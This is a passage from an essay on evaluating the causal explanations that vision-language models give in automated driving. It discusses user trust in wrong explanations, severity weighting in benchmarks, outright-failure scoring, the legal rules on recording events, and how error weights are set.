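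On the remaining ride, the explanations were too vague to reveal any error. They used "vehicle" for everything moving except pedestrians and "traffic sign" for every traffic light. People felt about as safe (4.89) and as calm (2.81) as they did with specific, mostly correct explanations. A developer who wanted only to reassure passengers could therefore make the explanations vaguer instead of more accurate.

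In both studies people could see the road and knew what a pedestrian looks like. The results are different when the error is harder to recognise. In *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) asked 160 people, in four groups of 40, to identify the architectural styles of buildings. Three groups received advice from an AI system, and the advice was always correct. One of these groups also received explanations that pointed to features visible in the picture but did not justify the style named. These explanations are much closer to a causal error than the invented cyclist is, because the features are there and only their connection to the conclusion is wrong.

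| Group | Correct with AI advice (%) | Correct afterwards, alone (%) | Score for explaining the styles (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60.8 | 51.3 | 57.2 |
| Advice only | 87.9 | 65.4 | 62.4 |
| Advice and correct explanations | 92.5 | 72.5 | 60.0 |
| Advice and wrong explanations | 86.0 | 63.3 | 54.6 |

The first group had no advice at either stage. People who read wrong explanations were later worse at explaining the styles than people who had only the advice. They also made more mistakes during the task than people who read correct explanations, even though the advice was always right. Spitzer and colleagues also conclude that wrong explanations damage people's ability to do the task alone, but the evidence for this is weaker. The nine-point gap between the two groups with explanations was not statistically significant, and people with wrong explanations still scored higher than on their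 first test.

Average trust in the AI system was almost the same with wrong explanations (47%) as with correct ones (49%), so the errors do not seem to have reduced people's trust much. This is worrying for crash reports, whose readers may also trust explanations that are confident but wrong.

An explanation can also make bad driving look acceptable. In *Cognitive Biases in User Interaction with Automated Vehicles* (2025), 34 people watched real clips of Tesla's driver-assistance software, four of which showed it making a mistake such as turning into the wrong road. On a scale from −2 to +2, agreement that the car had behaved appropriately averaged −0.14 without explanations and 0.56 with them. This evidence is weak because each clip seems to have appeared either always with an explanation or always without one, so the difference may come from the clips themselves. One of the published averages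 (−2.06) also lies outside the scale.

### Severity in existing benchmarks

Some traffic benchmarks already take severity into account, though they rate events or scenes and not errors in explanations. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Language and Vision Meet Road Safety*, describe SeeUnsafe, a system that uses a VLM to search traffic-camera footage for accidents. It splits a video into clips and labels each one normal (0), near-miss (1) or collision (2). If $\hat{y}_k$ is the label of clip $k$, the label of the whole video is

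$$\hat{Y} = \max_k \hat{y}_k$$

A majority vote would label a video normal if two of its three clips were uneventful and the third showed a crash. Taking the maximum keeps the crash, but it also keeps every false alarm. If the model wrongly flags 5% of normal clips, and these errors are independent, it will flag about 14% of normal videos with three clips and 64% of those with 20.

SeeUnsafe also includes a score for explanations. A language model acts as judge, comparing each explanation with a reference and giving separate marks out of 100 for the scene, the road users and the justification, meaning the reasons for calling the event a collision, a near-miss or normal. The formula allows a different weight for each part, and the judge's prompt describes the justification as "the most important component", but the headline results weight all three equally.

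The choice of weights affects the marks. The table shows the marks for videos that SeeUnsafe classified correctly with GPT-4o. In the last column, the justification counts for half the mark and the other two parts for a quarter each.

| Videos | Scene | Road users | Justification | Equal weights | Justification counts half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 54.6 | 43.7 | 50.8 | 49.7 | 50.0 |
| Collision | 46.7 | 44.1 | 23.6 | 38.1 | 34.5 |

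The justifications were much worse for collisions, where a reader is most likely to depend on them. Weighting all errors equally partly hides this. GPT-4o is old and graded its own answers, so the scores are weak evidence about current models.

In Drive-P2D, Tang and colleagues had two experts rate the risk in each scene from 1 (minimal) to 5 (severe). Scenes that averaged 4 or more form a high-risk subset, which has about a quarter of the benchmark's questions. The models' average scores were higher on this subset than on the whole benchmark, mainly because the leading models made better decisions in it. One possible reason is that severe hazards are often easy to see.

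Reporting causal errors separately for high-risk scenes would be an easy improvement on a single average, but it wouldn't measure how dangerous each error is. In a scene with a child running into the road, a wrong explanation of a traffic light two junctions ahead may not matter. In a quiet street, "The road is clear because the bus has moved off" could be very dangerous if someone is about to walk out from behind the bus.

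Kaufman and colleagues come closer, because they rate each misstated action by what would follow if the car acted on it. However, they used these ratings to study passengers, not to score a model. No published scheme appears to weight the causal errors in traffic explanations by the harm they could do. The same approach would work for causes, with each error rated by what could happen if a driver, an investigator or a planner treated the stated cause as the real one.

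### Lower marks or outright failure

Even with good weights, an average lets correct links offset a dangerous error. Suppose an explanation gives nine harmless links correctly, each with a weight of 1, but omits one critical link with a weight of 3. Its weighted recall is 9/12, or 0.75. With $n$ correct links of weight 1, the score falls below one half only if the critical link's weight is above $n$. A model could therefore dilute any fixed weight by producing longer explanations.

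The alternative is to fail an explanation outright for certain errors, however good the rest is. For a supervising driver, these might include saying that an occupied path is clear or omitting the road user the car is braking for. For a crash report, they might include swapping the two drivers' roles. DashBench's judge already works partly this way, since it must reject an explanation that misrepresents who caused the danger. Similarly, when engineers using ISO 26262 combine several safety goals into one, the combined goal takes the highest level among them rather than an average.

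Failing an explanation outright for any critical error treats one such error the same as five, so it can hide progress during training. It also depends heavily on the checker, for the same reason that SeeUnsafe's maximum does. A checker that wrongly finds a critical error in 5% of correct links would fail about 40% of correct ten-link explanations.

Whether to fail an explanation outright or weight its errors depends on how the result will be used. A developer filtering training labels can tolerate losing many good ones, so outright failure makes sense. Someone comparing two versions of a model needs finer distinctions and would do better with a weighted score and a separate count of critical errors, since adding the two together would bring back the original problem.

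### What the law requires

Rules for automated driving mostly require records of events rather than causal explanations. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, requires the vehicle to record when the system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over, starts an emergency manoeuvre or detects a collision. Each entry must include the date and time and, where appropriate, a reason from a fixed list that includes "unplanned event" and "system failure". The record could show that the system prompted the driver to take over because of an unplanned event, but not that the event was a cyclist coming out from behind a van.

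The EU's 2022 regulation on approving fully automated vehicles also requires records of events such as collisions. Claims that EU law requires more deserve some caution. Omeiza and colleagues cite Article 12 of the EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, as an example of a rule that vehicles' explanations should meet. That article covers how organisations tell people what they do with their personal data and does not mention driving decisions. The EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that significantly affect them, but only for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, not for braking by a car.

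In the United States, NHTSA's standing order on crash reporting requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance and to include a written narrative. The company is responsible for the narrative, and the order does not require the vehicle to generate an explanation. None of these rules sets a standard for how accurate a VLM's stated causes must be, but the recorded data can still help test those causes. For example, if the log shows that emergency braking began before the light changed, the explanation "braking because the light turned red" is false.

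### Who should set the weights

One objection to weighting is that the weights are subjective. Two experts could disagree about whether omitting a cyclist is three times or thirty times as bad as omitting a puddle, and a developer could choose weights that favour its own model.

*Robusto-1 Dataset* (Cusipuma, Ortega and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that people's views on what might have gone wrong vary widely. Nine people and six VLMs answered 15 questions about each of seven dashcam clips from Peru, including what would have had to happen for the driver to crash. The researchers turned the answers into vectors and measured how similar the patterns of answers were. The models answered much like one another on every kind of question. People answered closed questions similarly, such as whether the situation was hazardous, but showed almost no similarity on the counterfactual and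 hypothetical ones.

The method measures whether answers are alike, not whether they are right, so similar answers do not make the models better judges of danger. The models may agree because they learned from much the same text, and people can give different but equally true answers to an open question about how a crash might have happened. The study included few people and clips, so it supports only the modest practical conclusion that a panel setting weights should rate specific errors on a fixed scale instead of freely describing the possible consequences. Some of the agreement on closed questions comes from having fewer possible answers, so the panel's members would also need to rate the errors independently and publish how often they agreed.

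The main reply to the objection is that an unweighted score also has weights, because it treats the puddle and the cyclist as equally important, which few people would defend. Ratings under ISO 26262 also rest on judgement, but engineers have to write down their reasons, so others can challenge them. Publishing the error weights before testing any model would make it harder to choose them to suit a result.

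The exact weights often don't change which model ranks higher. Suppose that in 100 clips, model A omits a minor causal link ten times, while model B makes no minor errors but once describes an occupied crossing as clear. Model B ranks higher if all errors count equally, but model A ranks higher if the false "clear" is more than ten times as bad as a minor omission. Experts who would put that figure at 50 and at 500 therefore agree on the ranking. If their estimates fall on both sides of ten, the ranking depends on the weights, and separate counts of the two error types are more useful than a single score.
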